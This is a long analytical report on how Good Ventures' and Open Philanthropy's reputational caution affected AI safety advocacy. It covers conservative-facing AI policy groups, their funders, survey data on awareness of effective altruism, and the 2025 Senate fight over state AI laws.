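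Such a rule would most hurt the groups that grantmakers know least. In AI policy, that means new groups and probably conservative ones, since Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in the field had more contacts on the left. Conservative groups could lose out even if the donors had no objection to conservatives, so a shortage of conservative grantees might show only that staff were unsure what the donors would think.

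Open Philanthropy's written reply to the podcast did not settle who was to blame. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Aceso Under Glass's post concluded from the responses that Open Philanthropy could not evaluate unusual projects and chose staff who would not notice. Another replied that Habryka thought the staff would do a fine job if Good Ventures did not constrain them. Habryka, the main critic of those constraints, said this was not his view. He believed Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even after allowing for the donors' limits, though he was much less confident about this.

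Another commenter thought the podcast oversimplified Moskovitz's motives, something Moskovitz had complained of others doing. The objection matters more for Moskovitz's character than for the rule, because a donor who is tired of defending grants and has no time to discuss them would make his staff as cautious as one who fears bad press.

Good Ventures ruled out Lightcone's whole area instead of judging Lightcone's particular risk, so Lightcone is not an example of the rule. No group has publicly shown that Open Philanthropy's staff thought its risk was low but rejected it because the donors might disagree.

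### What Lightcone's loss means for advocacy

Lightcone is a 501(c)(3) charity, not a lobbying group. It did not brief congressional staff or draft bills, so losing its grant did not directly prevent any meetings with lawmakers. It also kept working. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) listed its projects as LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, the Lighthaven event venue and the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, and said it needed about $2 million to get through the next year.

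That is not far below the $2.25 million a year that the 2022 grants would have provided, if the recorded figure is right. Other donors had kept Lightcone going, but it had to appeal to the public for money, and by Habryka's earlier account its staff had taken large pay cuts. Lightcone had an advantage over CAIP because the people who valued its work most were LessWrong's readers, who could give money, while the people CAIP served worked in Congress.

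Any effect on advocacy would be indirect. Open Philanthropy's surveys suggest that LessWrong has helped people get into AI safety work, and some of them may go on to policy jobs. A weaker site could mean fewer recruits several years later. It might also mean fewer advocates whom critics can link to the rationality community, which some people who want to reach conservatives would welcome. Nobody has measured either effect.

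### What these cases leave out

Outsiders' explanations for why a group was refused funding often differ from the funder's. One forum commenter wrote that it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work on research projects, because of its leader's public stances. Eli Rose, who led the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests was not a factor in the refusal. Rose had reason to defend the decision but had taken part in the evaluation, while the commenter was guessing.

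The groups that speak publicly are also unrepresentative. Green-Lowe wrote his appeal when CAIP was weeks from closing, and Lightcone had already lost its grant when it spoke out. A group that hopes for money from the same funders next year has good reason to stay quiet. Groups that got their grants seldom write about how close they came to losing them, or what they gave up to keep them. If some dropped a Republican adviser or a conservative event to protect their main grant, neither case would reveal it.

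Better records would make it easier to detect reputational caution in decisions about groups that do apply. Green-Lowe spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored applications against written criteria. A housing program could earn up to 3 points, for example, for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to score applications this way, mainly so that they would make better decisions and applicants would know what funders wanted. If funders scored a group's work before considering its associations, a high score followed by a refusal would be clear evidence that something other than quality decided the outcome.

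Even perfect scores would miss people who never applied. For example, a Republican congressional aide might think of starting an AI safety group, hear that the largest donor avoided conservatives, and take another job. The aide would not appear in any funder's files and would have no rejection to complain about. To find such people, researchers would have to ask conservatives who work on technology policy whether they had ever considered starting such a group, and what stopped them.

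## Whether a donor's reputation harms the groups it funds

If a donor's reputation would hurt a group more than the money would help it, declining the grant protects the group's work. Muehlhauser's remark that some organizations have more impact with money from elsewhere points to this possibility. The risk of such harm is probably the best defense of Good Ventures' reluctance to fund conservative advocates.

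How much reputational harm would justify forgoing a grant depends on what other money is available. Suppose a grant would let a policy group meet with 60 Republican offices a year instead of 20, but some of the 60 would refuse because of the donor's name. The group is still better off with the grant unless more than two thirds of the offices refuse. If another donor would pay for half the extra meetings, the group could reach 40 offices without the grant, and the threshold falls to one third. If another donor would pay for all of them, even a small loss is a reason to use that donor instead.

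A group can usually judge for itself whether a donor's reputation would harm it, since it knows its contacts better than a foundation does and is free to turn the money down. A donor has more reason to decide on the group's behalf when the harm would fall on others. For example, a scandal over one lobbying group might make congressional offices wary of every group with the same funder, and the lobbying group has little reason to take that into account. Moskovitz's worry about the "movement/EA brand" is of this kind.

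### Politico and the congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which traced the salaries of more than a dozen technology fellows to Open Philanthropy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were the Senate majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

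The critics Politico quoted were mostly academics who study the present harms of AI, along with specialists in government ethics. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing AI developers, an idea popular in the network, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows writing laws on subjects their funder cared about. None of the critics complained that Moskovitz supported Democrats.

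Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or steer fellows to particular congressional offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so it only slightly weakens Zwetsloot's account.

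None of the offices that answered Politico disowned its fellow. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator made his own policy decisions and benefited from fellows' expertise. A spokesperson for the Republican-controlled House Science Committee said its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Young's office came closest to distancing itself, saying its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Rounds's office did not respond.

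These replies predate the article, so they can't show what the offices did afterward. But Horizon was still placing fellows with both parties a year later, a point forum users raised against Habryka. Most of CAIP's 406 congressional meetings also took place after the article appeared, although its director was openly an effective altruist. Supporters and critics of the network agreed that Washington was very short of staff who understood technology, which gave offices a practical reason to overlook who was paying.

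### Attacks from the Trump administration

By late 2025 the most prominent attacks came from people who wanted less regulation of AI. That October, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about its lost influence (Fortune, 2025). He accused safety groups of trying to use their influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

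A few weeks later David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups worried about AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. Open Philanthropy replied that it favored technology, that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns, and that the work it supported was nonpartisan.

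As evidence of this money's effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The gap could have many causes, and the poll can't show that donations were among them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears these donors pay groups to publicize.

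Sacks already favored light regulation, so he would probably have opposed these groups whoever funded them. The donors' names made his opposition easier to argue in public. The names may have mattered more to a Republican congressional aide with no firm view on AI, who could now expect trouble with the White House for working with such a group. No group is known to have reported losing a meeting for this reason, but aides seldom give a reason when they stop replying.

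These attacks don't support avoiding conservative grantees. Krishnan complained that the safety lobby belonged to the left, and a funder that stayed away from conservative groups made that easier to believe. Replacing Moskovitz's money with Tallinn's or Buterin's would not have helped a conservative group much either, because Tallinn and Buterin were also on Weiss-Blatt's list.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

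The best-documented attempt to use a donor's name against a candidate took place in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. One of the candidates, New York state assemblyman Alex Bores, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. A super PAC called Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target. Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the group's founders wanted to make an example of him.

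In March 2026, Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, mailed voters a flyer tying Bores to Bankman-Fried. The flyer claimed that Bankman-Fried's associates were supporting Bores's campaign (Grigera Naón, 2026, *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*) and that Bores had received more than $100,000 in indirect support from Bankman-Fried's network in 2022 (Bloomingbit, *Pro-technology PAC attacks candidate over alleged receipt of Sam Bankman-Fried funds*). Think Big had earlier attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, and he had responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

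Bores lost in June 2026, with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39% when most ballots had been counted. But he had been an underdog from the start. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31% chance the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, after the flyer went out, and by no more than four in the May polls.

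The flyer clearly did not destroy his campaign, but nobody can separate its effect from everything else in the race. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and super PACs that favor AI regulation spent more than $19 million for him, much of it late in the campaign. Lasher had the outgoing congressman's endorsement and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reported that the attacks seemed to have raised Bores's profile by letting him run as the candidate who would regulate an unpopular technology.

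Some of the money spent to support Bores may have hurt him too. Most of the money supporting him came from a committee that Anthropic indirectly funded, and another committee received money from AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Think Big ran an advertisement calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. After winning, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race. One reader of Transformer's article thought Bores would have been more credible without Anthropic's millions. The donor that drew these complaints was an AI company, which suggests that ties to effective altruism were not the main liability with these voters.

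Industry donors had the same problem. In his concession speech, Bores attacked Leading the Future as the tool of "a handful of oligarchs". Gage reported that by the general election, a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". All five candidates it opposed that November lost, although most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

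Candidates may also avoid discussing AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's reputation. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to stay away from the subject. He had reason to exaggerate, but a candidate who expects $10 million in hostile advertising has good reason to keep quiet, even if no donor connected to effective altruism has ever given them anything.

### Whether critics attacked the work that Good Ventures dropped

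A commenter said in 2024 that hostile press coverage had mostly not been about the areas Good Ventures was leaving. The commenter named one possible exception, Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity had bought for conferences, and had also seen a few offhand remarks about digital sentience.

The attacks described above fit the claim. Politico wrote about AI fellowships and think tanks, Krishnan and Sacks attacked the AI safety lobby, and Think Big used FTX in its attacks. None of them mentioned shrimp, wild animals or digital minds. But attacks on AI advocates would rarely mention those topics anyway, so the commenter's broader survey of the press is better evidence.

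Good Ventures may also have left some areas before reporters noticed them. Another commenter in the same discussion thought research on digital minds was an easy target, and imagined a headline about millions of dollars for the welfare of robot minds that don't exist yet. Even his well-educated friends found the idea strange. His guess is reasonable, and the lack of such coverage so far doesn't disprove it.

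The guess doesn't extend to conservative policy groups. None of these attacks mentions the money Moskovitz gave the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023 and 2024, though critics on the left might well have attacked him for funding a conservative think tank.

### What Americans know about effective altruism

An attack on a donor's associations works best on people who recognize those associations. Few Americans recognize effective altruism, according to surveys mostly by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works closely with the movement. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes the first large survey, from April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed.

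| Survey | Adults asked | Claimed to have heard of EA | Estimate after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, after the FTX collapse | 1,000 | 22% | – |
| Rethink Priorities, February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1% to 2% |

The checks make a large difference because many people claim to know any plausible phrase. In the 2025 survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words and discounted those who couldn't. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, its reply to YouGov, calls the 22% figure "exceptionally unlikely to be true". The checks may have changed between 2022 and 2025, so the lower estimate in the last row is not good evidence that awareness fell. Rethink Priorities also ran the same survey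 with 4,890 adults between July and September 2024 and found about the same awareness as in 2025.

In a 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, Elsey found that 65% to 70% of the people who really knew of effective altruism felt positive about it, and 20% to 28% felt negative. The people who knew of it made up 1% to 2% of the sample, or about 55 to 110 people, so the margin of error is roughly 9 to 13 percentage points and a split by party would be very unreliable. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower on average (4.4) than those who hadn't (5.6). FTX may have caused the difference, but people who follow financial scandals could also judge more harshly in general.

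The parties differed more clearly among people who had not heard of the movement. After reading a short description of it, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt positive, while 4% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans felt negative. Most Republicans who did not feel positive were neutral. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The description was friendly and mentioned evidence, charities and risks such as AI, but not Bankman-Fried or billionaires.

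Only 4% of the sample claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, fewer than claimed to know the invented term. More claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) and FTX (16%), though both figures were slightly lower than in 2024. This probably explains why Think Big put Bankman-Fried on its flyer, since a connection to Open Philanthropy would have meant nothing to most voters.

Congressional staff may be more aware of effective altruism than voters are, since they are mostly graduates who follow politics for a living. *Pulse 2024*, the report on the 2024 wave, mentions earlier work at elite American universities suggesting that awareness there could average more than 10%, several times the national rate. Awareness might be higher still among congressional staff, though this is a guess. A donor's reputation could therefore make advocates' work in congressional offices awkward even if it does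 no harm with voters. No public survey appears to have asked congressional staff whether they have heard of effective altruism or what they think of it.

### Experiments on naming donors

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Dowling and Wichowsky studied attack advertisements by outside groups and told some participants about the groups' donors. Those participants were more supportive of the candidate under attack, which suggests that they discounted the message once they knew who paid for it.

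*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared attacks by candidates with attacks by unknown groups. The unknown groups' attacks were more effective, but once people learned about the donors, the two were about equally effective.

The findings don't transfer easily to AI policy groups. Participants saw an advertisement from a group they knew nothing about, while a lobbyist meets the same aides many times and can earn their trust. The effect should also depend on the donor. Few voters have an opinion about Moskovitz, but a conservative voter might discount a message from him more than one from a local business owner.

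No published experiment appears to have varied the funder of an AI policy message, though one would be cheap. Researchers could show Republicans the same argument for testing AI models and attribute it to a group funded by Moskovitz, by a conservative donor or by an AI company, or name no funder. They would need about 1,570 people for each version, or 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. The result would show whether the donor's name matters to the voters conservative lawmakers answer to.

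An experiment on congressional offices is harder but possible. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one in which an advocacy group asked 191 offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. Offices therefore respond to information about who is asking, but campaign donors have something to offer a lawmaker that a California foundation barred from supporting candidates does not. The same method could test whether naming a group's main funder reduces the number of meetings it gets.

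Lawmakers also have a reason to care about donors whom voters have never heard of, because an opponent could attack them over the connection and introduce the donor to voters in the most damaging way. An aide might therefore avoid a group even if a survey experiment would show that its donor barely hurts the group.

### Intermediaries and anonymous gifts

Passing money through another organization did little to hide its source in the cases that became public. Politico traced fellows' salaries to Open Philanthropy although Horizon paid them, and the arrangement became part of the story. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said it suggested an attempt to mask the program's ties to its funder. Donors can also be blamed for what their grantees do, as when San Franciscans blamed Moskovitz for a grantee's later support of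 Boudin.

Secrecy has a similar weakness. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes an email in which Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, shared a proposal for licensing AI developers and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final, but to a suspicious reader the request looked like concealment. A group that takes an anonymous gift runs the same risk. Anonymity protects it only until someone finds out, and then both the donor's reputation and the concealment harm the group. Advocacy nonprofits can legally withhold their donors' names, but a group that wants the trust of congressional offices may not want to rely on secrecy.

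A group is probably better protected if it has several donors. Many of Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source, and a group funded this way can tell a reporter exactly how much its most controversial donor gives. Zwetsloot could have answered Politico's question about Horizon's budget more easily if Open Philanthropy had paid for only a small part of it.

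## Conservative-facing AI advocacy and who paid for it

Between 2023 and 2026, several groups got conservatives to listen to them about AI. They are worth comparing with the groups that lost funding, because if they managed without Good Ventures, its reluctance may have done the field little harm. The table lists the most important ones. "None public" means that nobody appears to have named a funder, which the law allows.

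| Group | Founded | Leader | Main audience | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Principles Project | 2009 | Terry Schilling | Socially conservative voters, Republican politicians | Conservative and Christian donors |
| Institute for Family Studies | About 2009 | Michael Toscano (technology program) | Social conservatives, state lawmakers | Future of Life Institute, for AI work |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2014, as Lincoln Network | Zach Graves | Republican officials, the technology right | Good Ventures until 2024, Jaan Tallinn, Hewlett Foundation |
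| AI Policy Network | By April 2025 | Mark Beall | Congress, national security officials | None public |
| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2025 | Brendan Steinhauser | The public, journalists, policymakers | None public |
| Humans First | April 2026, in its conservative form | Amy Kremer | Trump supporters | None public |

### The groups' work and money

The Foundation for American Innovation is the only conservative-facing group known to have received grants directly from Good Ventures. Good Ventures listed the 2023 grant on its own website, so it was not hiding a conservative grantee. The 2024 exit grant was for "operational support", according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant*. Tallinn then funded the think tank. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $777,000 for its general support, about 80% of the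 $976,000 that Good Ventures had given it in two grants. This is the best-documented case of another donor filling a gap that Good Ventures left on the right. It may not be typical, because the think tank was already established and a new group would have had no record to show Tallinn's evaluators. Neither of Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions reports what the money achieved.

The Institute for Family Studies was influencing technology law before it worked on AI. According to its *Family First Technology Initiative* page, its work on children's online safety led to more than a dozen laws around the country. In 2025 it sent the Trump administration an AI agenda, *5 Pro-Family Proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan*, which asked for a presidential council on technology and the family. The Future of Life Institute paid for some of its later work with a $550,000 grant for a project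 called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The grant's page, Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), dates from July 2026, but Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists it among that year's awards.

The American Principles Project campaigns on social issues and opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its sister foundation received $1.2 million through the National Christian Charitable Foundation in 2024, $1 million through a Goldman Sachs donor-advised fund and $550,000 from the Restoration of America Foundation, according to tax filings in Grantable's *American Principles Project Foundation*. The first two gifts came from charities that manage other people's donations, so the original donors are unknown. None of the three is openly an AI safety funder, though the filings end before the moratorium fight began.

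The AI Policy Network makes the argument closest to that of AI safety researchers. It lobbies Congress on "extreme public-safety risks from uncontrolled superintelligence", according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, and has reported $130,000 of lobbying in four filings. It wants federal testing protocols and nonproliferation safeguards, according to Legis1. As a sign of interest in Congress, Legis1 cites the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill to have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. The network's president, Mark Beall, was the first person to run AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's center for military AI and has testified to Congress, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall*. He also comments on AI policy for Fox News. The network calls itself nonpartisan, but Beall's career means he can talk to Republicans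 about losing control of AI as a defense problem.

Steinhauser, a campaign strategist, was an early organizer of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. He launched the Alliance to teach the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI, International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* reports. It opposed the moratorium within weeks of its launch. Although the group worries about advanced AI in general, much of its campaigning has been about children and jobs. It has since criticized Meta and OpenAI over harms to children and started JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job losses that employers blame on AI. The count had passed 127,000 by April 2026, according to Wikipedia.

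### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s "From effective altruists to MAGA" (2026). In March 2026 it held a meeting in New York that included both an organizer from the left-wing Sunrise Movement and an associate of Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer told the *Examiner* that the joint effort could not work because the left and right used different language and organized differently.

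Humans First still works with people on the left in some places, which has worried some progressives. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that before a protest against a data center that Humans First co-hosted, progressives wrote to the local organizer because they feared the group also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights.

On May 18, 2026, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's supporters asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The signers included Bannon, Steinhauser, Toscano, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, and dozens of pastors and regional activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

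The Washington Examiner published its account of the group's origins the same day. It quoted the writer Jordan Schachtel, who accused the organizers of changing "the wrapper on a product" to sell regulation to conservatives. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that she had never taken his money. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists as cover. Open Philanthropy guessed that all AI safety philanthropy came to less than $200 million a year in 2024, so the $5.9 billion must include spending on other causes.

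The episode is some evidence that Moskovitz's name can harm a conservative group, since critics could use it even though the money was old and had gone to a parent organization. But it also suggests that avoiding conservative grantees does not prevent such attacks, because critics called Humans First a front although Good Ventures had not funded it directly.

### Good Ventures' money in Republican offices

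Good Ventures helped pay for the Horizon fellowship, which had fellows in the offices of two Republican senators in 2023, so the foundation did not simply keep its money away from Republicans. Skeptical researchers in POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* thought such staffers had too much influence in Congress.

But a fellow works for the senator, helps with whatever the office is doing, and cannot go on *War Room* to argue for a bill, as someone from an advocacy group could. Horizon could make a Republican office better informed about AI, but it could not give that office's voters a reason to care. Good Ventures therefore funded access to Republican lawmakers while declining some of the work that might have reached conservative activists.

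Two other groups worked closely with Republicans in state capitols despite their backgrounds. Encode, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, employs people who previously worked in Democratic politics and received money from the philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, has as many of the associations that worried donors as almost anyone in the field. He spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and later ran the FTX Future Fund.

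According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), Republican lawmakers in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee nonetheless introduced bills in 2026 that the two groups supported. The bills would require AI companies to publish safety plans. In Nebraska, the groups hired the same lobbying firm in early January, a Republican introduced the bill on January 15, and by mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the Republican who introduced the bill days later, and texted voters the results of a poll it had commissioned. The article treats this timing as a sign of outside influence. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that much of the interest came from the officials themselves. That is also possible, since lobbyists often register when they learn that a bill is coming.

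The Washington Examiner wrote that the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $520,000 grant to it. The fund awarded the grant early in the 2025 round, before the evaluators settled on $383,000. Encode received a recommendation of $516,000. Tallinn was therefore supporting groups that worked with Republican legislators as well as a think tank on the right.

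### Other donors who looked for conservatives

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up two special tracks, Freedom and Fairness, each with its own evaluators. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that some values are supported mostly on one side of politics, and that a separate track could encourage their strong supporters to apply. The 2025 call listed free speech, privacy and private property among its interests, according to the University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*. But the fund says neither track is meant to support left-leaning or right-leaning politics in general.

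The results fit that description. The Freedom evaluators recommended $14 million in 2025, far above the expected $2 million to $4 million, but they could consider applications from any track. Their largest recommendation, $1.6 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the next largest to a research program. Applications targeting only freedom received $1.1 million, about 3% of the round, while those targeting only fairness received $3.6 million. The Foundation for American Innovation appears to be the only clearly right-leaning American policy group on the list. It got slightly more from the Main evaluators ($402,000) than from the Freedom ones ($355,000), so it might have done well without a special track.

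The Future of Life Institute looked for conservatives more directly. Its call for proposals, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million and closed to first applications in February 2025. The institute invited projects with "specific political groups" and promised to prioritize bipartisanship, and it was unlikely to fund anything overly partisan. The 14 projects described under the call involve labor unions, parents, religious communities, Buddhists, artists and students. One supports a bipartisan, youth-led AI framework. None of the descriptions mentions a conservative political organization.

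Neither donor had Moskovitz's political ties, and each made large grants to one or two conservative groups. This fits Muehlhauser's claim that good right-of-center opportunities were scarce, but it does not properly test the claim. Neither fund was mainly looking for conservative groups, and conservative founders who had heard for a year that AI safety funding leaned left may not have been looking for the field's open calls.

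The Future of Life Institute also spoke to conservatives in its own name. Its comments on the administration's AI plan (Future of Life Institute, 2025) began with the need to "protect the presidency from power loss to an out-of-control AI". Under that heading, it proposed a moratorium on developing certain future AI systems. It also asked for AI models free of ideological agendas and for protection of American workers. In March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI companion apps.

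### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

The best available test of what conservatives would do about AI, and why, came in the summer of 2025, after Republicans put a provision into President Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said companies could not compete with China while obeying 50 sets of rules. The provision was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

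The bill was a budget measure, so the Senate could pass it with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule required each part to affect spending or revenue. To comply, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that states that regulated AI could lose money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts that opponents quickly warned this endangered all $42 billion in the broadband program, not just a new $500 million. The warning gave senators from rural states a reason to object that had little to do with AI.

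Conservatives who opposed the moratorium gave several reasons:

- A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against it. Their leader, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, credited Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee with defending states' rights, WPLN reported.
- Blackburn wanted to keep her state's protections for children and for musicians and other artists.
- Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, told Bannon's audience that it was an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech monopolists, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).
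- Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators, though they were not a conservative group as such.

The hard-line Republican House Freedom Caucus, the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, and Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul also opposed the provision to block state AI regulation for a decade, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, raised an objection closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates, writing on X that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

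Blackburn briefly accepted a weaker compromise with Cruz, but abandoned it after advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would still lose the protections she cared about under its wording. Bannon and Davis spent the last day urging listeners to call their senators. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. He also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Around 4:30 in the morning on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins that removed the provision (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)). Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it because he was opposing all amendments on principle (*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*).

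The margin exaggerates how many Republicans objected to the provision. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had already asked for its removal, and two more Republicans had expressed concerns. Once the provision was clearly going to lose, the others had little reason to vote for it. The result therefore depended on keeping about four Republican votes, and it is weak evidence of what the remaining Republicans thought about AI.

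### How much AI safety groups contributed

AI safety groups were on the winning side of the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, but it is hard to find a vote they moved. The Alliance for Secure AI was only a few weeks old at the time. The Future of Life Institute's May newsletter, *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* (2025), explained preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, and reported on a letter about AI from evangelical leaders to Trump. The Institute for Family Studies published a poll, which its *Michael Toscano* page lists among his publications, that found voters opposed the moratorium three to one. The Future of Life Institute's grant records don't show whether any of its money had reached the Institute for Family Studies by then. The Center for AI Policy, which had a former Republican legislative director on its staff, was running out of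 money in the same weeks.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists interviewed by The Verge credited the outcome entirely to Bannon and Davis. Axios gave more weight to advocacy groups, which had noticed the broadband problem and the loophole in the Tennessee compromise. Each side probably overstates its own part. But the opponents with the most influence over Republican senators were governors, conservative broadcasters and Blackburn herself, and nothing suggests that AI safety donors had paid any of them.

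### Preemption after the vote

Industry pushed for federal preemption again within months, and Trump publicly endorsed it in November 2025, around the time of a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption (Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*). Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the administration has since tried to discourage the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. The coalition found it much easier to block preemption in Congress than to restrain the president.

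The letter Humans First organized met the same obstacle. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view in the White House in May 2026 was that the United States would win the AI race through light regulation, and even officials who supported testing models had backed away from requiring government approval.

The coalition's breadth also limited what it could agree on. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would have written a version of the strongest state rules for advanced AI into federal law and given the government's AI testing center more money and authority. In return, it would have preempted many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan over it. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety groups had tied themselves to child safety campaigners, unions and populists who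 would never trade state laws for narrow protections against advanced AI. He says he liked the draft and thinks it would probably have failed anyway. Still, his argument points to a drawback of relying on conservatives who came to AI through other issues. They are useful for blocking bills but may be unwilling to accept the compromises needed to pass one.

### Whether earlier funding would have changed the agenda

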